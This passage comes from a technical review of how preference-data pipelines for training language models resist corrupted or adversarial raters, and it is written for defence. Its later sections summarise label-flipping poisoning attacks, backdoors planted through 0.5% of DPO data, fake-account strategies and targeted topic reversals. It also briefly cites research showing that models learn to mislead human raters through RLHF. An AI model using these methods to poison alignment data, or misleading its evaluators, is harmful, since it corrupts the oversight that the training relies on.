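A developer can also leave the raters alone and correct for their errors during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate a noise matrix, whose entry C_ij is the probability that an item with true label i carries the recorded label j. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, has three steps:

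1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to predict what label an item would receive, right or wrong.
2. Run it on the verified items. The estimate of C_ij is the average probability the classifier gives to label j on verified items whose true label is i.
3. Train a new model g. On untrusted items, compare the recorded label j with Σ_i g_i(x) · C_ij, the probability of seeing j if g is right about the item x. On verified items, compare the true label with g directly.

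The two-world example shows why this can defeat an adversary. Suppose again that honest raters never err and that 60% means A is the right answer on 60% of pairs. In world one, a sixth of the labels are false votes for B, so an item whose right answer is A is labeled A with probability 5/6. Dividing the recorded 50% share for A by 5/6 gives 60%. In world two, the same correction with that world's matrix gives 40%. The untrusted labels look the same in both worlds, but the developer can use the verified items to tell which matrix applies. If the developer checks 30 recorded labels on items where A is right, about five will be wrong in world one and none in world two.

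The order of the two outputs in a comparison is arbitrary, so the matrix usually reduces to a single flip rate f. The corrected Bradley–Terry model is then Crowd-BT with a single reliability, 1 − f, for the whole panel, and it works even when f is above one half.

In the experiments of 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted image and text datasets at strengths from 0 to 100% and averaged the test error over all strengths. They repeated this with verified shares of 5%, 10% and 25%. The overall averages for three of the six datasets were:

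| Dataset | Verified labels only | All labels, no correction | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten classes | 29.4% | 42.6% | 6.9% |
| Film reviews | 28.5% | 35.0% | 22.0% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 25.3% | 41.5% | 18.4% |

These tests corrupted labels at random, using one fixed matrix for the whole dataset. The method assumes that the matrix is the same for every item in a class, and an adversary can break that assumption by choosing which items to mislabel. If it reverses every label on a topic that makes up 2% of the data, the estimated flip rate is about 2%. A model trained with that estimate fits the data best by learning the wrong answer for the topic, because every item in it has the same wrong label. Training directly on verified items helps a little here, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but most of the method's gain comes from the matrix.

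### Weighting labels and raters

Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, estimate no error rates. They look for the weights on the training examples that produce the model with the lowest loss on a small clean set. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every choice of weights, so they approximate it at each training step. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i, and g_v the gradient of the average loss on the clean set. Before the weights are scaled to sum to one, example i gets a weight proportional to

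max(0, g_i · g_v).

This method uses an example only if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the verified items. It can therefore reject one falsely labelled item and keep another item in the same class, whereas the matrix treats all items in a class alike.

Reweighting examples relies on the clean set being unbiased, or "representative of the task", as *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2024) puts it. Suppose the clean set contains no medical questions, and an adversary always prefers the medically wrong answer when that answer is also clear and polite. The clean set favours clear and polite answers, so training on the false labels improves performance on it, and those labels get positive weights. Researchers are still working out the theory of these methods. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) analyses a general version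 that keeps a weight between 0 and 1 for every example and alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. Its analysis covers label noise in general rather than preference data.

If the developer knows who gave each label, the weights can apply to whole raters. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each rater with a trusted reference set. As in the filter by Konstantinov and colleagues, rater j's discrepancy d_j is the largest difference in any rule's error rate, here between that rater's labels and the reference set. The learner then chooses weights w_j that are non-negative, sum to one and minimise

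Σ_j w_j · d_j + λ · √(Σ_j w_j² / k_j),

where k_j is the number of labels from rater j. The first term favours raters who resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight, which reduces random error. With a very large λ every label counts equally, and with λ near zero all the weight goes to the closest rater. The developer can choose λ by testing on the reference set.

Suppose two honest raters have discrepancies of 0.05 and four corrupt ones have discrepancies of 0.6, with 100 labels each and λ = 1. The formula splits the weight evenly between the two honest raters and gives the corrupt ones none. The filter, which compares raters with one another, would keep the corrupt majority. The formula's penalty is gradual, so in a panel of five honest raters and one with a discrepancy of 0.08, the sixth would get about a third of an honest rater's weight.

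Konstantinov and Lampert report that in their 2019 experiments the method had lower error than training on all the data or on the reference set alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried. The guarantee assumes that the reference set is a random sample from the target distribution and that each rater's labels are independent draws from that rater's own distribution. A rater who lies about 2% of items can change any rule's error by at most two percentage points, which is less than the chance variation in 100 labels, so that rater keeps nearly full weight. Very flexible models cause the same problem here as in the filter.

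### Growing a dataset from a verified seed

*Skywork-Reward-V2* corrects labels in preference data on a large scale. The team collected 40 million comparisons from public sources, over 99% of them with prompts or answers written by language models, and curated 26 million for training. Fewer than 500,000 went through full human verification, so there were more than 50 training pairs for every fully verified pair.

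The first stage ran for eight rounds. Human annotators built a gold set of verified pairs under a strict protocol that required them to check factual claims by searching the web and to have code run. The team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the gold set, and looked for unverified pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. Several language models then labelled those unverified pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels as examples.

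The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs. They added about five million pairs to the dataset because the original labels agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. The team also reversed the labels of discarded pairs, and adding reversed pairs to the 26 million raised the largest model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

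One experiment isolates the human contribution. It compares the first-stage procedure with a version that filters the same data using only language models and a reward model. After eight rounds, the average benchmark scores were:

| Training data | No human guidance | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Filtered, with rejected labels reversed | 74.5 | 83.0 |

Unfiltered data scored 72.2. Reversing labels added four points when verified data guided the decision and almost nothing otherwise. Because the comparison removes all human input, it can't separate the gain from training on the verified pairs from the gain from using them to guide machines. A smaller experiment on the first round separates the two better. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to a starting score of 71.0. Adding human curation brought the total gain to 2.3 points, and including similar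 verified pairs in the language models' prompts added another 0.9.

Labels from trusted people also help much more when those people check the answers carefully. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. They raised it by 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which included using search engines and AI tools.

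These experiments measure quality but don't test resistance to adversaries. The public data contain many ordinary mistakes, but nobody added coordinated false labels to see whether the procedure would remove them. When people reviewed samples of the second-stage decisions, they agreed with 86% of the two reward models' decisions to keep a label and 92% of their decisions to reverse one. If the 86% figure holds for all five million pairs, people would dispute about 700,000 of them. That may be tolerable if the errors are scattered, but an adversary would try to concentrate them.

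### What a verified set does not cover

A random set of 1,000 verified comparisons contains about ten from a topic that makes up 1% of prompts. Suppose honest labels match the verified answers 75% of the time and an adversary reverses every label on that topic. Total mismatches rise from about 250 to 255, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 14, so a developer who looks only at the total will not notice the reversed labels.

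Checking the topic separately works much better. An alarm set at six or more mismatches out of ten would go off 92% of the time if the adversary reversed every label, but only 38% of the time if it reversed half of them and 2% if it reversed none. A developer who checked 100 topics this way would therefore get about two false alarms even with no adversary.

Many topics are rarer than 1%. In the Skywork data, editing accounts for 0.41% of prompts, role playing for 0.37% and brainstorming for 0.16%. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about four on editing, four on role playing and one or two on brainstorming, with a 20% chance of none on brainstorming. These are broad categories, and a narrower topic, such as a single medicine or political party, would be rarer still.

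A developer can cover rare sensitive topics by verifying extra items from them. For a topic that makes up 0.1% of prompts, getting 56 verified items takes about 56,000 random checks but only 56 targeted ones. The enlarged set is no longer a random sample, so the developer must weight its items to match each topic's natural share of prompts before using it for reweighting or source comparison. The developer also can't list every topic an adversary might choose. The Skywork procedure focuses on pairs that resemble the reward model's known mistakes, but a mistake is known only if the gold set contains an example of it. Verifying items on which raters disagree, as Awasthi and colleagues do, can reveal a targeted topic that nobody listed, if some honest raters also label items from it.

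### Who verifies the verifiers

Verified labels come from people or models that can also be wrong. If their errors are random, the main effect is that testing raters takes more questions. When 10% of the verified labels are wrong, a rater with 75% accuracy appears to be right 70% of the time, and a rater with 60% accuracy appears to be right 58% of the time. The gap narrows from 15 points to 12, and the test needs about 95 questions instead of 56.

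Errors that verifiers share are harder to deal with, because the developer judges everyone else against them. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset, against a committee of eight highly rated reward models. No model agreed with the human label for 7% of the pairs, one to three agreed for another 19%, and all eight agreed for 37%.

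Three people re-labelled 160 of the pairs and explained their choices, to find out which side was right. They tended to agree with the committee. Where all eight models and a majority of the three people disagreed with the original label, that label was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. But agreement among the three people, corrected for chance, was only fair to moderate. For many pairs about harmful requests, they judged both answers bad, an option that neither the original raters nor the reward models had. A committee of models can therefore find many errors with little human effort, but its judgment on a disputed pair is weak evidence of which answer is better.

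The same concern applies to the Skywork gold set. Fewer than 20 annotators produced it, some of them authors of the paper, so one corrupt annotator with an average workload would control at least 5% of the verified labels. Each false label could then serve as an example for many machine-made labels. The annotators could also consult language models, including some of those that labelled the rest of the data, so the two sets of labels may contain the same mistakes. A second verifier would expose some of these errors by checking a random sample without seeing the first answers or using the same tools. Liu, Wang and colleagues also point out that a company that hires experts to check its raters then has to find a way to assess the experts.

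A factual label can be checked without relying on the panel, for example by running the code or reading the cited source, but a label on a matter of taste can only be checked against the judgment of people the developer chose to trust. The Skywork annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded those they couldn't decide, and the team acknowledges that its protocol may not fully capture minority preferences. A gold set built this way contains few of the questions on which honest people are almost evenly split, where an adversary needs the fewest false labels to change the result.

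## How far real preference pipelines meet the assumptions

A developer needs an account number with every label and many labels from each person to compare raters, and several independent judgements of the same item to compare answers. Few public preference datasets provide both, and OpenAI has published little about its raters since 2022.

### What projects record

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, who supplied training data for an early AI assistant. OpenAI selected people who did well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies collect preference data, the test mainly measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers. The contractors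 agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

Anthropic spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing rather than filtering workers by the quality of their labels, because its researchers expected people who wrote well to judge well too (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). The crowdworkers' choices later matched the researchers' own only about 63% of the time.

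If all disagreement came from independent errors and everyone were equally accurate, OpenAI's 72.6% agreement would mean that each person was right about 84% of the time, and Anthropic's 63% would mean about three quarters of the time. A majority vote would then tolerate corruption of about 40% of OpenAI's raters and 34% of Anthropic's. Some of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste, so these estimates are rough.

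OpenAI has disclosed much less since then. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reviews published pipelines and finds that technical reports often justify their choice of raters, instructions and checks only partly or not at all. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many labels each of OpenAI's current raters gives, or how many people judge the same pair.

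Among public datasets, MultiPref comes close to what the methods need. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of its 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) counts 227 raters, all with identifiers. They gave an average of about 184 labels each, though some gave very few.

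Other datasets lack something the methods require. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2, another widely used preference dataset, comes without rater identities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which most comparisons have a single label, and keeps only the small part with at least two. In another of its datasets, the "raters" are reward models.

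Newer projects vary widely. *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, has many experts score each image. *TaP* (2025) uses language models as raters and checks a sample of their choices against people's. The table compares these projects with the practices of 2022:

| Project | Raters | Labels, checks and agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Screening test; 73% agreement between raters |
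| Anthropic, 2022 | Selected crowdworkers | Spot checks of writing; about 63% agreement with researchers |
| MultiPref, 2024 | 227 crowdworkers and experts | Four labels per item; two experts agree on about half of the items |
| *HPSv3*, 2025 | Experts | 9 to 19 per image; agreement threshold of 0.9 |
| Omni-Reward, 2025 | Three people per item | Discarded the 15% of items with conflicting labels |
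| *TaP*, 2025 | Language models | Over 90% agreement between models; about 80% between people |
| PluriHarms, 2026 | 100 people | Everyone rated the same 150 prompts; no verified answers |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the projects by quality. A strict agreement threshold can also let corrupt raters veto items, as Omni-Reward's does. If its 0.9 threshold means that at least 90% of raters must give the same answer, a corrupt rater could block the item on 61% of nine-person panels at ε = 10%.

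### Disagreement among honest raters

Jha's comparison of crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref gives a rough idea of how large honest disagreement (η) can be. On 2,885 items, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two pairs still gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties as a separate label, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two groups disagreed about as often when one model was much better than the other as when the models were closely matched.

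Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and outside experts had judged the same answers. On 246 items where neither group disagreed internally, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Most of these differences average out. In MultiPref, replacing the crowdworkers' labels with the experts' changed a model's overall win rate by about 1.9 percentage points (the standard deviation across the six models) and didn't change the ranking. But Jha calculates an 86% chance of at least one change in rank on a similar leaderboard with ten models.

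With 184 labels per rater and ε = 0.1, the corruption floor in Qiao and Valiant's bound corresponds to an error of about 0.26 points in a preference share. Even a 1.9-point difference between experts and crowdworkers would cause an error about seven times as large if a developer wanted to know what experts prefer but asked crowdworkers. A developer with many labels from each rater may therefore gain more by choosing a representative panel than by improving the defence against corruption.

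The effect on individual items may matter more for a reward model, which learns from single comparisons. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between rater groups but tested only language models acting as judges. All three judges agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. A developer who uses such a judge to verify labels could therefore move the reference answers towards the crowdworkers' views.

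Merging the labels can also hide how strongly people feel. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that when people's preferences differ, no algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons can always recover the population's average scores, even with unlimited honest data and only two raters. Suppose everyone chooses A over B 74.5% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is then 1.07 higher than B's for everyone. If instead half of the people are indifferent and the other half choose A 99% of the time, the overall share for A is still 74.5%, but the average score gap is 2.3. Grouping enough labels by rater would distinguish the two populations.

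Some answers do not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often almost unrelated. They think raters' judgments of political neutrality or emotional support can be similarly unstable, though less often when one output is clearly better. The theory of grouped labels assumes that a rater's labels are repeated draws from a stable distribution, which does not hold in such cases.

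Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always applies the same meaning will pass a test with repeated questions, but a filter that compares raters with one another may still remove them for disagreeing with the majority.

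More specific questions can reduce this kind of disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. With separate questions, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Under the same simple model of independent errors, the separate questions would raise each rater's accuracy from about 74% to about 80%. The share of corrupted raters that a majority vote can tolerate would rise from about 33% to about 38% for helpfulness and 37% for safety.

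### Errors that raters share

Developers can rarely check whether errors are independent, because they don't know the true answers. Data from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) allow a rough test. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, and with the researchers 72% of the time. We would expect this if raters and researchers were each right 83% of the time and erred independently. In that case, the majority of three raters should match a researcher 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, close to what independence predicts. However, the test cannot detect errors that raters share with researchers, because these count as agreement.

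Discussion raises agreement, but it can also spread errors. In the same project, two researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 95% on ones they had discussed. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labeled by 70 full-time crowdworkers, went further by having a quality-control team check labels against the research team's standards and accept a batch only if agreement was at least 90%. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The crowdworkers had probably learned to apply the standards more accurately, but they would also have learned any mistakes in them.

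Whether such training is desirable depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes between raters who apply the designers' judgement to new cases, raters who provide independent evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide on the public's behalf. Agreement with the designers' answers is a sensible check on raters who stand in for the designers, but a poor one on a panel meant to represent the public, because a representative panel will disagree if the public does.

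Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra labels. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the average of r labels is only as precise as the average of

r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent labels. With ρ = 0.5, nine raters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two.

Working conditions are another possible source of correlation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could change what raters prefer. If raters who work under the same conditions all changed in the same direction, agreement checks would miss the change. They propose a plan for testing this but report no data on whether the effect exists. A direct test would need records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks, which preference datasets usually lack.

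AI raters may share errors because they learned from similar data. In *TaP*, the agreement rate was about 80% between people, usually close to 80% between people and models, and over 90% between models. If people and models all erred independently, we would expect models to agree with each other about 80% of the time too. The extra agreement may come from shared mistakes. But some models may have been more accurate than people, since the highest agreement between people and a model was about 90%.

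An AI system can also mislead several human raters in the same way. For the experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers hired 45 people to judge a model's arguments and, after a training phase, dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. If many raters on a panel blindly agree with the model, adding more like them only makes its mistakes look better supported.

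### When accounts are cheap

All the guarantees for grouped labels assume that a different person controls each account. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, warn that an adversary could create fake accounts, take over real ones, join a labelling platform or pay existing raters. Their experiments change labels directly, so they do not measure how easy any of these would be. The risk is probably greatest for public voting sites and feedback buttons, where a new account may cost almost nothing. A vendor that interviews and pays its raters makes extra accounts more expensive, but checking a rater's identity does not reveal whether they have taken a bribe.

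Suppose that 450 honest people give 200 labels each and an adversary can supply 10,000 labels. The adversary can divide these among any number of accounts:

| Adversary's accounts | Labels per account | Share of all accounts | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10% | 10% |
| 500 | 20 | 53% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 96% | 10% |

The corrupted share is 10% in every case if the developer pools the labels, but an adversary with 500 accounts already has a majority if every account gets equal weight. The median account is then likely to be fake, and Konstantinov and colleagues' filter could keep the fake accounts and remove the honest people. Grouping labels by account can therefore do more harm than pooling them when accounts are easy to create.

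The adversary also no longer has to keep each account's answers plausible, because an account with one label has no record to compare.

Fake accounts weaken repeated labelling too. If the developer draws five accounts at random for each item, an adversary who controls 53% of the accounts supplies most of the labels on about 55% of items. With 10% of the accounts, it would do so on fewer than 1%.

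A developer could ignore accounts with fewer than 200 labels. The adversary would then need 451 accounts and 90,200 labels for a majority, instead of the 10,000 labels it has. But language models can produce labels cheaply, and if most honest people on a public voting site vote only a few times, the rule would exclude them. When honest people each give only a few labels, grouping offers little protection even without fake accounts.

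Verified answers still help, because the developer can use them to check each account's accuracy instead of counting how many accounts agree. But every new account needs its own gold questions. The developer also cannot simply give less weight to accounts with similar answers, because this would penalise honest people for agreeing. Procaccia and colleagues show that near-copies of an output distort ordinary reward learning, and correct for this by giving less weight to similar outputs.

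### What small amounts of corruption have done

Many of the measurements cited in papers from 2025 and 2026 come from experiments done in 2024 or earlier, on models that are now old. Wu and colleagues tested an adversary who could choose which labels to flip to promote or demote particular outputs, in language-model safety, robot control and recommendations. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, cites an experiment on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that experiment, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of how the share of flipped preferences affects overall performance.

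| Corrupted share | Setting | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of labels | Language-model safety, with chosen flips | Nearly 100% success |
| 0.5% of preference data | Backdoor in a model trained with DPO | The backdoor took hold |
| 1–10% of labels | Other tasks in Wu and colleagues' study, with chosen flips | Nearly 100% success in many cases |
| 10% increase in flipped preferences | General performance | Up to 30% lower win rate |

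*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites results from the PoisonBench benchmark, in which the effect of corrupted labels grew roughly with the logarithm of their share. Under that pattern, going from 1% to 2% adds about as much harm as going from 2% to 4%, so each additional false label does less harm than the one before.

The success rates describe narrow goals, and theory suggests that larger changes need more corruption. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that, for DPO in a simple class of models, the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data pull training away from the adversary's target. It also cites work by Nika and colleagues (2025) showing that an adversary who can only add data must add a number of comparisons proportional to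 the size of the original dataset to mislead the system. This is compatible with success at 0.3%, because 0.3% of a larger dataset is also a larger number of labels.

### Defences with and without rater identity

Wu and colleagues also tested defences developed for other kinds of data poisoning. None worked consistently, and the attack on language-model safety remained almost 100% effective. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), which analyses the fewest label flips an adversary needs, also describes existing defences as offering limited protection.

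Some newer defences address preference data directly but still treat the labels as anonymous. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes deleting the comparisons that would do the most harm if their labels were false. In the models it analyses, flipping a label changes the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how different the two outputs are. A developer can therefore rank the comparisons by potential harm before training, without knowing which labels are false. The developer chooses K, the largest number of flips to guard against, and deletes the top K comparisons. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

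The guarantee covers every possible set of up to K flips, including those chosen by an adversary who knows the defence. It limits the total error by adding a limit on the error from deleting honest comparisons to a limit on the error from the flips that remain. Both limits depend on K as a share of the dataset, so collecting more data with the same corrupted share does not reduce them to zero.

The explicit formula for this limit is never lower than the corresponding limit for ordinary training. Without any defence, K flips can change the gradient by at most the combined effect of flipping the K most influential comparisons, and the formula adds further terms to that amount. The theorem therefore limits the harm but does not prove that deletion reduces it. In the experiments, deletion helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact comparisons.

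Xu and colleagues use the same kind of formula as Crowd-BT, but with a flip probability for each comparison instead of a reliability for each rater. They estimate this probability from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable the text is, and how strongly the model already favours one answer. When the estimate exceeds one half, training can push the model towards the recorded loser. The method relies on what the model learns early in training, before it fits the errors, to tell correct labels from reversed ones. If an adversary reverses every label on one topic, the model may learn the reversed labels from the start, and none of the three features identifies the topic.

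Huang and colleagues use rater identity by fitting a Dawid–Skene model with three possible answers (A, B or a tie). They discard the comparisons that the model classifies as ties and give more weight to those on which reliable raters agree. They combined this with three training methods on two language models and two datasets. Scores rose in 32 of 36 cases, 15 of them significantly. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, one model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the other's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with a training method that was unstable on this kind of data.

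The estimated reliabilities in MultiPref averaged 0.646, where random answers would score about 0.33. A few raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer who removed everyone with a low score would therefore remove raters who had only just started. The method also raised the share of comparisons it treated as ties from 12% to 29%. Some of these comparisons were probably unclear, but honest people may disagree on others.

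HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues grouped labels by their position in each item's list, as if the first label always came from the same person. This may capture some regular differences in quality, but it would not isolate an adversary. If corrupt raters make up 10% of the panel and their labels land in random positions, every position has about 10% corruption, so none looks unreliable.

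Huang and colleagues' main experiments use the disagreements already present in the data and add no adversaries. Hosseini and colleagues added raters who reversed every preference, but only in simulated robotics, and those raters did not adapt to the defence. These experiments therefore do not show how well tracking rater identity would protect a language model against someone who knows the method and keeps most of their labels honest.

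### A panel of 500 raters

A hypothetical pipeline illustrates how much the protection depends on the target. Suppose 500 raters give 200 comparisons each, 100,000 in total, and 10% of the raters are corrupt. The developer records who gave each label and assigns items at random.

If all the comparisons bear on one quantity, such as how often people prefer brief answers, each rater supplies 200 relevant labels. Now suppose that the adversary targets a topic that accounts for 1% of prompts. The topic has 1,000 comparisons, and each rater supplies about two. The table shows the corruption term in Qiao and Valiant's lower bound, ε/√(2k), and the error it implies in a preference share. The last column gives the error that the adversary can force according to a direct calculation for a nearly even preference, with the number of raters unlimited:

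| | Relevant labels per rater (k) | ε/√(2k) | Implied error | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity | 200 | 0.005 | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| 1% topic | 2 | 0.05 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Pooled labels | 1 | 0.071 | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

For the targeted topic, the formula gives a floor close to the one for pooled data. The direct calculation shows no benefit from grouping two labels, because a rater who votes once for A and once for B gives no evidence about which answer is more popular, and the remaining records separate the two possible worlds no better than single labels do. One more label would lower the adversary's limit by a third.

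If the 50 corrupt raters always choose B on this topic, they reverse any honest majority for A below about 55.6%. They can answer honestly on all other topics, so their overall records look normal.

Random assignment still protects the developer from the most efficient attacks by raters, but not from someone who can edit the stored dataset. In a dataset of this size, 0.3% of the labels is 300, fewer than two raters produce. But if the 300 comparisons most useful to an adversary all belong to the targeted topic, an adversary with two accounts will see only about four comparisons on that topic. To control 300, it would need about 150 accounts, or 30% of the panel.

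The developer could collect ten labels on each of the topic's 1,000 comparisons. This would require 9,000 extra labels, or 9% more work, and give every rater about 20 labels on the topic. The formula's value would fall from 0.05 to 0.016, and the error in the direct calculation from 5.6 points to 1.6. This improvement again depends on each person's answers varying from one comparison to the next.

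The extra labels also allow a majority vote on questions that have a right answer. If honest raters are right 73% of the time and corrupt raters are always wrong, a single label is right 66% of the time, and the majority of ten labels is right 84% of the time, with ties broken at random.

Verification would be more effective for factual questions. At the Skywork team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, checking all 1,000 comparisons on the topic would cost $100 to $700, and the developer would no longer need the raters' labels for them. But this works only if the developer knows which topic to check. Verifying all 100,000 comparisons instead would cost $10,000 to $70,000 and take 33 to 50 weeks at that team's pace.

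Verified labels are less useful when the topic is a matter of taste. With a random sample of 100 trustworthy people, the estimated share of honest raters who prefer a given answer would have a standard error of about five percentage points, almost as large as the error the adversary can cause. Halving that standard error would take 400 people.
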